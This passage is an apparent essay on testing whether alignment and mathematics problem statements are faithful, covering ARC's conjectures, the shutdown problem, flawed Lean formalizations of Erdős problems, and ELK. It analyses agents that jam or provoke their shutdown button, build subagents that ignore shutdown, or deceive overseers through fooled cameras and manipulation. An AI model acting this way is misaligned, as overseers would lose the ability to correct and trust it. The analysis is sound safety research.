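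For a reversible circuit C with 3n-bit inputs and outputs, ARC uses P(C) to name the coincidence that no input ending in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros. When n is 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambled its inputs at random, each of these would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that ends in ten zeros, so about a thousand should do so. The chance that none did would be around 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. For any n, it would be roughly e^(−2ⁿ).

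Some circuits have the property anyway. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the zeros at the end into ones, which is a perfectly good reason. ARC conjectures that every circuit with this property has a reason that a computer could check. More precisely, there is a verification algorithm V that takes a reversible circuit C and an extra string of bits, called the advice. V runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. And:

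- for every C with property P, some advice string of polynomial length makes V accept;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no such string exists.

The advice is supposed to work like an explanation, which V then checks. V can still accept circuits that lack property P. For example, a circuit that leaves the first third of its bits alone and scrambles the rest has about a 37% chance of having P. There may be nothing to distinguish the circuits that have P by chance from the others, in which case V has to accept both.

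The 99% matters because at 100% the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most computer scientists doubt. NP = coNP means roughly that whenever a puzzle has no solution, there is a short proof of this that a computer can check quickly.

ARC tried two earlier versions of the conjecture. The first used circuits that output a single bit, and the coincidence was that the output is always 1. But many natural kinds of random circuit do this anyway, so it isn't surprising. V could also succeed by trying a few inputs, without using the advice. The next version used circuits with half as many output bits as input bits, and the coincidence was that the output is never all zeros. Trying a few inputs no longer worked, but random circuits still didn't behave like random functions. Reversible circuits seem to solve this, although ARC says it would revise the conjecture again if somebody found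 another trivial verifier.

ARC is interested in the conjecture because it wants to explain why a trained neural network makes far fewer errors than a random one. It could use such an explanation for safety, for example to estimate the risk of rare failures. Other researchers disagreed about whether such explanations always exist, and the informal claim was hard to argue about. ARC is unusually clear about what the answer would change, saying that it might lose faith in its approach and change direction if the conjecture turned out to be false.

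Nobody appears to have proved or refuted the conjecture. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture*, a forum post, proves that under an extra assumption, the conjecture implies an arbitrarily stronger version of itself. In *refuting NCP*, a sceptic wrote down some versions of the principle to gather evidence about it, but then added a note that these "don't count". The sceptic expects the principle to hold for many systems for "dumb reasons", but not in general. Meanwhile, as *Competing with sampling* explains, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has reorganised its research around a goal it finds more concrete: beating random sampling at understanding what networks output.

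A judge can check a conjecture line by line. For example, a footnote in the Alignment Research Center's post argues that testing for property P is hard by constructing a new circuit from an existing one. According to the footnote, the new circuit has the property exactly when the original can output 1, but it actually has the property exactly when the original can never output 1. The error doesn't affect the conjecture, and the argument needs the corrected version.

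An answer may be harder to check than the form suggests. ARC suspects that the conjecture, if true, can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics. The best result a funder could hope for might then be a specific verifier that seems to work, and experts would have to judge how convincing it is.

### A list of conditions that no known design meets

The shutdown problem is a list of conditions. Soares and colleagues consider an agent that chooses whichever action has the highest expected utility. They want a utility function that does at least the following:

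1. It gives the agent a reason to shut down if somebody presses the button.
2. It gives the agent no reason to prevent a press.
3. It gives the agent no reason to cause a press.
4. It gives the agent a reason to build other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it makes the agent pursue its normal goal.

Each condition sounds easy to meet, but meeting one makes the others harder to meet. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent gets a utility of 10 from its normal goal if it keeps running, and people are 50% likely to press the button. The agent can jam the button, which lowers the chance of a press to 10%, or provoke people, which raises it to 90%. Either action reduces what it gets from its normal goal by 1. The table shows the expected utility of each action for different shutdown rewards.

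| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Jam the button | Provoke a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

The agent jams the button if the reward is too low and provokes people into pressing it if the reward is too high. Soares and colleagues prove both results in general. A reward of 10 works here only until the agent's prospects change. If it won the lottery, for instance, it would again have a reason to jam the button.

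They therefore try utility indifference, which adds a correction to the shutdown reward so that the agent always expects the same utility whether or not somebody presses the button. This stops it from spending effort to jam the button or provoke a press, but it breaks the condition about building other agents. Suppose the agent is writing software for construction machines. Software that obeys the button takes slightly more work, so writing it earns 9.9 on the normal goal instead of 10. If the software ignores the button, the machines will keep running after a shutdown, which the shutdown reward scores at −1,000. But the correction cancels the −1,000, so the agent expects 9.9 from the obedient software and 10 from the disobedient software, and it writes the latter.

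Conditions 4 and 5 conflict here. An agent that pursues its normal goal exactly as before will not give up even 0.1 to keep the machines obedient. Telling it to put their obedience above everything else doesn't work either, because it might spend enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could shut down.

Utility indifference also gives the agent a reason to press its own button. Suppose it gets utility 10 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5. The correction makes the agent plan as if nobody will press the button. If it builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads. The agent therefore values building the arm at 10, and builds it.

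Thornley shortens the list to three: the agent shuts down when somebody presses the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursues goals competently. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) uses nearly the same three. Thornley's theorems cover a wider class of agents than the 2015 ones. The first theorem applies to any agent that meets six conditions:

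- Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- It thinks at least one step ahead.
- It doesn't care in itself whether it has tried to tamper with the button.
- If it is indifferent between two prospects, it doesn't mind probability moving from one to the other.
- Its preferences are transitive, so if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
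- It prefers a higher chance of getting the thing it prefers.

Such an agent will try to prevent a button press if it would rather keep running, and to cause one if it would rather be off.

Thornley's second theorem shows why it is difficult to build an agent that doesn't care whether its shutdown button is pressed. Imagine an agent that could discover between 0 and 5 facts in either a short life or a long one. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer when the length is the same. There are 36 ways to pair one of the six short lives with one of the six long ones. If the agent's preferences are also complete, meaning that it always either prefers one of two options or values them exactly equally, it can be indifferent about at most 6 of these pairs. It will have a preference about the other 30 or more, so it will often have a reason to interfere with the button. A third theorem shows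 that more patient agents will give up more now to control the button later.

The theorems also help people look for solutions, because an agent that reliably leaves its button alone must violate at least one of the conditions. For each condition, Thornley asks whether developers could train a useful agent to violate it and whether that would help. At first glance, he finds none for which both answers are clearly yes. But he is exploring agents with incomplete preferences, which could prefer more facts when comparing lives of the same length and have no preference between lives of different lengths.

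Thorstad describes an experiment in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents of roughly this kind to collect coins on small grids. The agents learned to choose almost at random between shorter and longer games. He objects that this gives up too much. Even when a longer game offers far more coins, the agent chooses it only about as often as the shorter one, and the resulting loss has no upper limit.

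Thorstad also objects that the setting of Thornley's first theorem doesn't include anyone asking the agent to stop. His dog wants to eat something disgusting, but drops it when he asks. Similarly, an agent could take a request to shut down as a sign that something has gone wrong, and many agents would then want to stop. This is a good reason to include the request. But it only helps if the agent cares about what people want, and the example of the agent that hands out opiates shows that its makers can be mistaken in thinking they built it to care.

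Other critics question what is on the list. Thorstad drops the ban on causing the shutdown button to be pressed, because he isn't convinced that it's bad for an agent to encourage shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) argues that even systems whose goal is to be shut down needn't manipulate people into shutting them down.

When a problem statement lists conditions, a judge can check whether each condition is necessary, whether anyone has proved that the conditions conflict, and which condition a proposed solution gives up. The third check is especially useful because an unstated weakening of "competently" can make a solution appear to meet the whole list.

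### How formal to be

A problem statement can leave an important word undefined for a while if people already agree about the cases that matter. Christiano and colleagues did this with "know". Similarly, Thornley never defines "competently", but his theorems need only a few assumptions that almost anyone would accept, such as that a competent agent has many preferences and is at least slightly patient.

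The word "useful" causes trouble once somebody has a serious candidate solution. Cullen and colleagues measured usefulness by comparing the coins an agent collects with the most it could have collected in a game of that length, so an agent that passes up a longer game with many more coins can still get a perfect score. According to Thorstad, they know that people ordinarily mean something else by "useful". Their score made progress easy to measure but left out what he thinks matters.

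ARC's abandoned conjectures show another danger of fixing definitions early. Both were precise, but one treated a circuit always outputting 1 as a coincidence, which it turned out not to be. If ARC had offered a prize for that version, someone could have won it by running the circuit a few times.

But formalizing a problem can also reveal difficulties that prose hides. The five shutdown conditions stop sounding compatible once somebody writes down what it means to pursue the normal goal "otherwise". *Utility indifference*, a page on the forum LessWrong, credits the researcher Stuart Armstrong with having "invented the crisp problem of utility indifference", even though his solution failed.

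A rough rule is sometimes enough to define a term. Jacob Hilton, replying for ARC to questions about the conjecture, says that what counts as an outrageous coincidence should be judged by the complexity of the statement rather than by mathematical taste. Ten bits can describe about a thousand possibilities. If each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true by luck, and those need no explanation. A coincidence is outrageous only if it is much less likely than you would expect from the length of its description.

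It is sensible to define a word once a serious proposal depends on it, and until then to give clear examples of what does and doesn't count. Authors should also say which parts of the statement they would be willing to change. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls its newer matching sampling principle only a "semi-formalization", and *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes how work on concrete technical problems has clarified the larger questions, which has led to further technical progress. This suggests that work can start from a partly formal statement, as long as someone later corrects it.

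## Checking that the statement is faithful

A judge usually can't solve a problem just to find out whether its statement is faithful, but three simpler tests catch many of the faults, and one person can run them in an afternoon:

- Try to cheat. Look for a loophole solution, an answer that meets the letter of the statement and leaves the original worry untouched.
- Check that an honest solution would pass. Imagine an answer that really does remove the worry, and see whether any condition rejects it.
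- Trace each condition back to the harm. For every failure that the statement forbids, say what would go wrong in the world if it happened.

The matching sampling principle is a good statement to practise on, because the researchers who proposed it found a loophole in their first version and published both the loophole and the repair.

### What the principle is for

ARC starts from a simple safety plan. Developers build a detector that returns 1 if a model's output is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. They search for kinds of input that lead to catastrophes and train the model to stop producing them. This requires them to estimate how often the detector returns 1. They could run the model on random inputs and count, but that takes far too long if catastrophes are rare.

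Someone who understands how the system works can avoid most of that effort. In ARC's example, the detector outputs 1 only if three conditions all hold for the output. Each holds for one input in a million, independently of the others, so the chance of all three is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating that by counting takes about 10¹⁸ samples, while estimating the three chances separately and multiplying them takes about 3 million. Both estimates would be rough, because each event being counted would turn up only about once.

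Multiplying the three probabilities works only if the events are independent. If they always happened together, the true chance of all three would be one in a million, and the multiplied estimate would be too low by a factor of a trillion. An estimator therefore needs a correct account of the network's structure.

### The principle, term by term

ARC conjectures that an estimate reasoned from a network's structure can be as accurate as random sampling at the same cost. Its first version of the principle has four ingredients:

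- M_θ is the function to estimate, which here means the model and the detector joined together. M is the architecture and θ is its parameters. The function takes a string of n bits, x, and returns a number.
- π is the explanation, a formal description of the structure of M_θ. It can be about as long as θ, and people don't have to be able to understand it.
- ε is the tolerance. A smaller ε demands a more accurate estimate and allows more time.
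- G is the estimator, an algorithm that takes θ, π and ε and estimates the mean of M_θ(x) over all inputs.

The claim is that every architecture has an estimator G, and every setting of θ has an explanation π whose length is at most a constant times that of θ, such that for every ε above zero:

1. G runs in time O(Time(M_θ)/ε²), which is at most a constant times as long as running M_θ on 1/ε² inputs.
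2. (G(θ, π, ε) − mean of M_θ)² ≤ ε² × variance of M_θ.
3. G is "mechanistic".

The first two conditions come from the error of random sampling. If you average N random outputs, the expected squared error is the variance divided by N, which is ε² times the variance when N is 1/ε². For example, an ε of 0.01 corresponds to 10,000 samples. If M_θ returns 1 for half its inputs and 0 for the rest, the variance is 0.25, so the squared error can be at most 0.000025 and the estimate has to be within 0.005 of the truth.

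### Trying to cheat

To find a loophole, it helps to look at what the solver gets to choose. Here the solver chooses π, and the time and error bounds don't restrict what goes in it. So π can contain the correct mean, and G can print it. The number is short, printing it takes almost no time, and the error is zero. The principle only requires that a suitable π exists, so this solution counts even if nobody could have computed the mean, and it teaches us nothing about the network.

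ARC repairs this by giving the function a second input, a random string of bits called the context, c. The function becomes M_θ(c, x), and G also receives c. But π has to be fixed without knowing which c will come up. If μ(c) and σ²(c) are the mean and variance of M_θ(c, x) over x, the new error bound is:

average over c of (G(θ, π, c, ε) − μ(c))² ≤ ε² × average over c of σ²(c)

Cheating would now require π to contain a separate answer for each context. A context of 100 bits has about 10³⁰ possible values, so the table of answers would far exceed the length limit. The trick still works for very short contexts, since ten bits need only 1,024 answers. But the principle covers every architecture, including those with long contexts, so the trick can't establish it.

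An even simpler way to cheat is random sampling. G could ignore π, run M_θ on 1/ε² random inputs and average the outputs. On average this meets the time and error bounds, because they describe what sampling achieves. Only the word "mechanistic" rules it out, and ARC has no formal definition of it.

Loosely, a mechanistic estimator deduces its answer from the structure of the function, while sampling generalises from examples. ARC illustrates the difference with an explanation that suggests only that the mean is 0. Suppose G tries a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampling estimator would answer 1. A mechanistic estimator would answer 100/2ⁿ, counting only those hundred inputs, because it has no structural reason to expect the same from the others.

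A mechanistic estimator can still run the network. If π shows that only the first ten bits of the input matter, G can try all 1,024 combinations of those bits and average the results. ARC's rule of thumb is that an estimator is mechanistic if it avoids random and pseudorandom sampling, but ARC admits that this isn't entirely correct. For example, an estimator that prints an answer stored in π does no sampling, but it isn't mechanistic.

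ARC considers its opinions about what counts as "mechanistic" strong enough to guide its own research. That's reasonable for a small team whose members can ask each other what they mean. A funder who wants outsiders to work on the principle should first check that several readers apply "mechanistic" in the same way. A prize would need a definition of the word, since otherwise an entry that uses random sampling could win.

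The repaired principle has another gap, because it only claims that a good explanation exists. A proof of that might give developers no way to find the explanation, which would leave them no safer. ARC therefore has a "train and explain" version, in which a training algorithm T turns a random seed s into parameters θ. For every T, there must be an explaining algorithm that turns the same seed into π and takes at most a constant times as long as T. The error bound now averages over seeds as well as contexts. The explaining algorithm is meant to follow the training run and build up π as the network develops. If this took as long as training, the total compute would double, which ARC thinks is a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

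### Checking that an honest solution would pass

An author closing a loophole can easily rule out real solutions too. For example, ARC could have tried to be safer by requiring an accurate estimate for every context instead of accuracy on average. But a context could contain an entire program for M_θ to run, and π can't describe a program that nobody has chosen yet. The estimator would then have to understand arbitrary programs without help, which ARC considers too much to ask.

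Requiring the estimator to beat sampling every time would also be a mistake. Suppose again that only the first ten bits matter, and that the outputs for the 1,024 combinations are effectively random. With time for 512 runs, a mechanistic estimator and a sampling one would both have a squared error of around 1/512. The mechanistic one would do slightly better, but it has no more structure to use. If the principle required a big improvement here, even an estimator based on a perfect understanding of the network would fail.

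A judge might also want G to verify that π is true, but the explaining algorithm can't always give a short proof. For example, if the training algorithm tries many settings of θ and ends up with one whose mean is unusually high by pure luck, the explaining algorithm can detect and report this but can't prove it briefly. ARC could let G run longer by a factor of the length of θ, so that it wouldn't have to rely on such reports. For a network with a billion parameters, that would make G roughly a billion times slower, which ARC doesn't expect to be feasible.

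This test is useful for other problem statements too. Thorstad drops the ban on an agent causing its own shutdown, arguing that the ban would rule out some safe agents.

### Tracing each condition back to the harm

ARC worries that a model might do something catastrophic so rarely that its developers miss it. The time limit is relevant to this worry because developers won't use a method that is too slow. But O(·) ignores constant factors, so an estimator that takes a million times as long as sampling would satisfy the principle. ARC acknowledges that an algorithm it is developing might be slower than sampling in practice.

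The error bound is harder to connect. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸ and the developers can do a million runs, so ε² is 10⁻⁶. When a function returns 1 very rarely and 0 otherwise, its variance is about equal to the chance of a 1, so the bound allows a squared error of about 10⁻²⁴. An estimator that always answers 0 has a squared error of 10⁻³⁶, and it would keep passing until the budget reached about 10¹⁸ runs. At any feasible budget, then, an estimator can meet the error bound while putting the chance of a catastrophe at zero.

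ARC's argument for safety needs an extra step. ARC expects an estimator that matches sampling in all cases to do much better than sampling on trained networks, because trained networks have so much structure. This is plausible, but proving the principle wouldn't by itself prove it. The principle also takes the detector as given, so it doesn't help if the model can fool the detector.

ARC's weaker bound is a sensible choice, as long as funders realise that the important claim about trained networks is still separate. Requiring an estimate within, say, a factor of ten of the true chance would be much closer to what developers need. But it would probably reject legitimate solutions, because some rare events happen for no structural reason and nobody can estimate their frequency without finding them.

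### Misstated problems in mathematics

Mathematics has the best records of unfaithful problem statements, because people and computers keep trying to solve the problems. Many involve Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem.

*Formal Conjectures* uses Lean, and its maintainers have sorted the 291 faulty entries they fixed by what went wrong:

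| Type of fault | What happened | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation | The Lean version left out a condition or got the logic wrong | 140 |
| Semantic | Something in Lean had a different meaning from what the writer expected | 103 |
| Implicit convention | The source relied on a condition that experts take for granted | 23 |
| Reporting | The wording changed as people repeated it, usually through typos | 15 |
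| Syntactic | Lean read the expression differently, for example because of a misplaced bracket | 9 |
| Mathematical | The source was not what its author intended | 1 |

About 87% of the faults arose in translation, and the other 39 came from the source. These are only the faults that somebody noticed, so the maintainers audited a sample of 100 statements, mostly solved problems and simple checks, to better estimate the error rate. They found 14 that were unfaithful and consider this a lower bound. Seven were slightly different problems that were at least as hard, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended. This suggests that errors that make a statement too easy to prove are less common than other errors, at least in a collection that people review carefully.

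Some faults are hard to spot. One definition was supposed to pick out polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, such as x² + x + 1. But Lean also gives a polynomial a coefficient of 0 for every higher power, and 0 is even, so no polynomial satisfied the definition. Testing it on x² + x + 1 would have revealed the problem. The maintainers now ask for small tests like this with every new definition, and the collection has 2,144 such tests. An author who defines "honest" or "competent" for an alignment problem could test the definition in the same way.

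*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes similar errors in five other collections used to test AI systems. Some statements were trivially true because their conditions contradicted each other, so nothing could meet them. Others subtracted natural numbers, for which Lean gives 3 − 5 as 0. *OEIS Open* (2026) explains that conjectures about integer sequences are less risky to formalize, since they mostly use elementary operations instead of long chains of definitions. By this standard, words like "know" and "useful" are very risky.

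Several of the Erdős questions were easy only because of their wording. Problem 728 asks for whole numbers a, b and n such that a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)!, with a, b > εn and a + b > n + C log n, where ε and C are positive constants. But if ε < 1, a = b = n works for large n, because both products equal n!·n! and a + b = 2n > n + C log n. The corrected version in *Formal Conjectures* also requires a + b < n + C′ log n, for any C′ > C, which rules out this answer when n is large.

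An AI system then solved a version of problem 728 before people had agreed on what the question was. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), Kevin Barreto announced a proof by Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, on 4 January 2026. It wasn't clear whether the proof answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. Members of the website's forum identified the version they considered the real problem, and the next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether the argument could be extended to it. People now regard the problem as fully solved. *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (2026) describes the result more cautiously, as an answer to a strengthened version of an ambiguous question.

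Problem 918 is a clearer case of a problem that can be solved through a flaw in its statement. A graph is a set of points with links between some of them, and its chromatic number is the fewest colours needed so that linked points always have different colours. The problem asked whether a certain kind of infinite graph exists in which every subgraph of a given infinite size has a chromatic number of exactly ℵ₀, the smallest infinite number. The answer is trivially no, because a subgraph can leave out links, and one with no links needs only one colour. Requiring the subgraphs to keep all the original links between their points didn't fix the statement. AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem-proving system, found a trivial solution to that version too. *Formal Conjectures* traces the error to two papers by Erdős. The 1968 paper says "at most" ℵ₀, but the 1969 paper omits "at most".

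Faulty statements seem to be common. The maintainers regularly run AlphaProof and similar systems on the whole collection, and when they inspect the proofs and disproofs, they mostly find errors in the statements. They therefore check any result on an open conjecture by hand. Someone writing an alignment problem could similarly ask an AI system to find the easiest answer that meets every condition.

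Sometimes the fault is in an assumption that seems unrelated to the problem. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) rejected a formal version of Vaught's conjecture, which says that a theory in logic has either countably many countable models or as many as there are real numbers. The formal version follows immediately from the continuum hypothesis, which says that no infinite size lies between those two. Mathematicians can neither prove nor refute the continuum hypothesis from the standard axioms, so they would have learned little about models from the formal version.

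A faulty statement doesn't always ruin a result. Boris Alexeev used Aristotle to prove a version of problem 124 with an unintended extra condition. The condition should have made the problem easier, but the proof never used it, so the proof also holds for the intended version. Before rejecting a solution, it's therefore worth checking which conditions it relies on.

When a problem had several possible readings, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a set of Erdős problems for testing AI systems, used the one that best captured the "spirit" of the problem, which was usually the hardest. This is a good default for preventing easy wins, but the hardest reading isn't always the one the problem's author cared about.

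### The Clay Institute's Navier–Stokes statement

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how the velocity and pressure of a fluid change over time under friction, pressure and outside forces. Mathematicians want to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with the speed growing without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. Fefferman (2022), in *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation*, gives the official statement, which asks for a proof of any one of four claims:

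| Claim | Space | Outside force | What the solver must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Infinite | None | Every suitable smooth start leads to a smooth flow that lasts forever |
| B | Repeats in every direction | None | The same as A |
| C | Infinite | Allowed if smooth | For some smooth start and force, no such flow exists |
| D | Repeats in every direction | Allowed if smooth | The same as C |

Fefferman lets solvers prove either that flows stay smooth or that they can break down, to give "reasonable leeway to solvers while retaining the heart of the problem". This choice makes it unlikely that the statement would exclude an honest solution. But claims A and C could both be true, because A says that flows stay smooth without an external force, while C says that they can break down when a force is allowed.

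An obvious way to cheat on C is to make the flow break down by applying an infinitely strong force. Fefferman prevents this by requiring the force to be smooth and to fade quickly over distance and time. He missed a condition in the versions where space repeats, and an erratum now requires the pressure to repeat too. Without that condition, a pressure that falls steadily in one direction could set the whole fluid moving with no outside force, and the same start could lead to many different flows.

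On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* a proof that a fluid starting at rest can break down under a smooth force while its energy stays finite. OpenAI says this establishes statements C and D, and it published both a written proof and a Lean proof.

The claim appears to meet the official statement. According to *Formal Conjectures*, the statement that OpenAI proved in Lean is the one already in DeepMind's collection, apart from minor changes such as notation. That makes it unlikely that OpenAI adjusted the question to suit its answer. It doesn't show whether DeepMind's version matches the Clay text. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) reports finding no announcement of an outside check on this by 20 September.

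Mathematicians have also questioned whether the Lean proof verifies the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct, but they found that it doesn't follow the written argument. For example, one estimate in the written proof needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version needs five. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong, but they think it needs the same peer review as any other proof, since Lean has checked a different argument.

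The reception has mostly been enthusiastic. Fefferman told Quanta Magazine that he was "thrilled that the problem was solved", and credited Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who developed the strategy behind the proof, as the heroes of the story. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) calls the announcement a milestone, but says only that the problem "may finally have been resolved". It also raises concerns about credit and about other researchers' lack of access to OpenAI's model. Official acceptance will take longer, because the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Rules* require a wait of at least two years after publication and general acceptance among mathematicians. OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize.

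The result leaves open the question that many people cared about most. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) says that most people who talk about "the Navier–Stokes problem" mean the versions without an outside force, which remain unsettled. Work on them has continued since the announcement. For example, *The Positive Defect Problem* (2026) sets out criteria for a search for breakdown without a force. Lean has checked every implication in it, but the Lean code covers only sequences and functions of time, and the fluid equations enter as assumptions. Its author acknowledges this, which helps because "verified in Lean" could otherwise mislead a judge.

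The Clay statement of the Navier–Stokes problem was faithful for anyone who wanted to know whether the equations can break down under a smooth force, but not for anyone who was curious about a fluid with no external force. Researchers writing an alignment problem that accepts several answers should imagine getting each answer on its own. If they would still be worried after one of them, they should remove it or explain what it leaves open.

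## Telling useful narrowing from a change of subject

A problem statement can have no loopholes and still miss the question people cared about, as the Clay statement did for some people. Philosophers have argued about the same difficulty with definitions, and their dispute is useful for judging what ELK left out and what later became of the problem.

### Carnap and Strawson

In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), the philosopher Rudolf Carnap argued for replacing vague concepts through what he called "explication". Someone takes a concept that works well enough in everyday talk, uses examples to clarify which sense they mean, and replaces it with an exact one. Physicists did this when they replaced "warm" with temperature, as did zoologists when they replaced the old idea of a fish, which included whales, with a narrower one.

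Carnap thought an explication could be judged only by how satisfactory it was, not by whether it was correct, and he gave four criteria for judging this. They apply quite easily to problem statements.

| Criterion | Temperature in place of "warm" | ELK in place of "AI might hide things from us" |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the old concept | Hotter things usually feel warmer, though metal feels colder than wood at the same temperature | A fooled camera is a clear case of the worry, but many other cases are missing |
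| Exact | A number on a scale | Two reporters that give different answers about the fake diamond |
| Fruitful | Physicists can use it to state laws about gases | People can propose methods and refute them |
| Simple | One number | One modified model and three conditions |

Carnap allowed a refined concept to differ considerably from the original. He accepted that zoologists excluded whales from the concept of fish, because the narrower concept let them make more true generalizations.

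Peter Strawson, an Oxford philosopher, replied in a 1963 volume of essays on Carnap's work that an exact scientific substitute does nothing for someone puzzled about an ordinary concept. He compared offering one to handing a physiology textbook to a person who sighs that they wish they understood the human heart. Carnap answered in the same volume that everyday language is like a pocketknife, useful for many jobs, but that some jobs need a special tool.

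Whether the textbook changes the subject depends on who is asking, since a medical student would be glad to have it. Someone judging an alignment problem usually knows who is asking and why, so they can test for Strawson's complaint by checking whether the exact answer would help the person who was worried.

Carnap's tolerance for dropping cases is riskier in alignment than in zoology. When zoologists stopped counting whales as fish, other zoologists still studied them. If a researcher leaves one kind of deception out of a problem statement, perhaps nobody else is studying it, and that kind could be the one that causes harm.

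### What ELK leaves out

Christiano and colleagues are open about how much they leave out. They call ELK a good candidate for the part of alignment that contains the "real meat", and then list things that other theorists work on and they don't:

- what people value, which is complicated and often inconsistent;
- the incentives of powerful systems that pursue a goal;
- what "agency" and "corrigibility" mean;
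- milder forms of optimisation, and the tendency of a measure to stop working once a system optimises for it;
- how to design a reasoner that is good at philosophy;
- decision theory, including how to reason about "counterfactuals", things that could have happened but didn't;
- what "honesty" means, or what it means to really understand what a model is doing.

They expect some of these topics to come up again on the way to solving ELK. They are waiting because they think it's hard to solve a problem, or even to say what a solution should look like, before a concrete situation calls for one.

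Eliciting Latent Knowledge also narrows the questions that people can ask. In a good future, people look safe on camera because they are safe, but many other histories would produce the same footage. The camera might be pointing at a film, the people might be machines or trained actors, or tiny computers might control their neurons. The AI only has to tell the ordinary history from all the others, without saying which of the others took place.

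Limiting ELK to questions with clear answers leaves out less than it seems to. Suppose an AI makes a strawberry from scratch. "Is it really a strawberry?" has no clear answer, so ELK doesn't cover it. But the owner can ask whether somebody picked it from a plant, whether that plant grew from the seed of another strawberry plant, and so on back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything strange. These questions are all clear, and a dishonest answer to any of them would count as a failure.

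### Would narrow answers be enough?

Christiano and colleagues think there's a good chance that honest answers to such questions would be enough to deploy powerful AI safely. But an owner also wants to know which of the AI's plans is best, and "how good is this plan?" is far from narrow.

They propose never asking it. Instead, a person looks at possible versions of themselves a day from now and asks plain questions about each. One version got dinner and another missed it, so the person picks the first. That future self then picks their favourite among the versions available to them, and so on through a long series of people who have had more time to learn and think. The AI predicts what the last person in the series would say about each plan, and chooses accordingly. The authors say they mean this as an illustration, and that it isn't fully precise or necessarily desirable. Laid out as premises,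 the argument is roughly this:

1. In a future that is going well, it is clear whether people are alive, healthy and free.
2. An AI can keep people safe and fairly happy while it competes for money and influence on their behalf.
3. People are content for AI to look after the basics now and leave the big decisions to their future selves.
4. People choose their successors sensibly enough for the series to end somewhere good.
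5. The AI can predict well enough what those people would say.
6. Something other than ELK can deal with manipulation that nobody notices.

If all six hold, a solution to narrow ELK would let people steer a powerful AI without ever defining what is good.

The paper defends the claim that safety is clear by arguing that once it's ambiguous whether people are alive or healthy, something has already gone wrong. That is convincing for murder and kidnapping, but less so for changes that people choose. A patient with a failing memory might accept an implant that gradually takes over more of their thinking. It could become unclear whether the patient is still healthy, or even the same person, although nobody did anything wrong. An AI that avoided every such case might have to refuse treatment that the patient wants.

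The idea that protecting people takes few resources is a claim about the world. If it took a great many, an AI that protected people would lose out to one that didn't, and perfect honesty would not change the result. The paper assumes that few are needed and doesn't argue for it.

Some big decisions can't be left for later, such as who controls the first very capable systems. ELK says that AI should provide the basics according to people's current moral views, but those views conflict. This brings back the problem of human values, which ELK leaves out.

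Small mistakes in choosing successors could add up until the series goes badly wrong. Christiano and colleagues accept this, and reply that people already run the same risk, because their choices today affect who they will be tomorrow. The reply is fair, but it shows only that the scheme is no worse than ordinary life. They also admit that people may need to change their surroundings slowly, since a new environment could affect their judgement in ways nobody notices.

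The paper argues that the AI needs to predict very little about the views of people far in the future. It only has to know that they won't want to be powerless, and a hostile AI would have to do similar reasoning about its own future copies. But the scheme does need answers to questions like "what would I say next week if you did this now and that later?", and the paper leaves open whether it's reasonable to expect them.

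The AI might also find it easier to make future people satisfied than to serve them well. The proposed remedy is that no one should judge a possible world they live in. In its 2026 overview, ARC calls the difference between making the world good and making the user think it is good "a real technical problem", and puts it in the part of its agenda that the overview's writer considers most neglected.

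The premise about unnoticed manipulation is the weakest. Suppose a brilliant marketer who cares only about paperclips shows you a ten-second advert, and five years later you decide to devote your life to making paperclips. You would see nothing wrong in how you got there, and ELK wouldn't flag it. The ELK report suggests comparing all the adverts you could have watched. Beforehand, you wouldn't have cared which one you saw, and nearly all the versions of you who saw a different advert think paperclips are a waste of a life, so the AI should side with them.

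They then give a counterexample to their own suggestion. Suppose people slowly go mad in every atmosphere except the usual one. The same averaging would then treat their mad conclusions as the right ones, because people would go mad in most possible atmospheres. To avoid this, they would give extra weight to conditions like those in which people evolved, so the AI has to know which conditions those are.

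The averaging also depends on comparing what happened with what could have happened, and counterfactuals were also excluded. The paper calls it "fairly plausible" that this would remain an open problem after someone solved narrow ELK.

The argument therefore doesn't establish that narrow answers are enough. But Christiano and colleagues would start with narrow questions anyway, because no known method can handle even those, and they tell most readers to focus on that reason. It's the better reason to fund work on ELK, although it only supports funding ELK as a step toward a solution, not as most of one.

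### Critics of the choice

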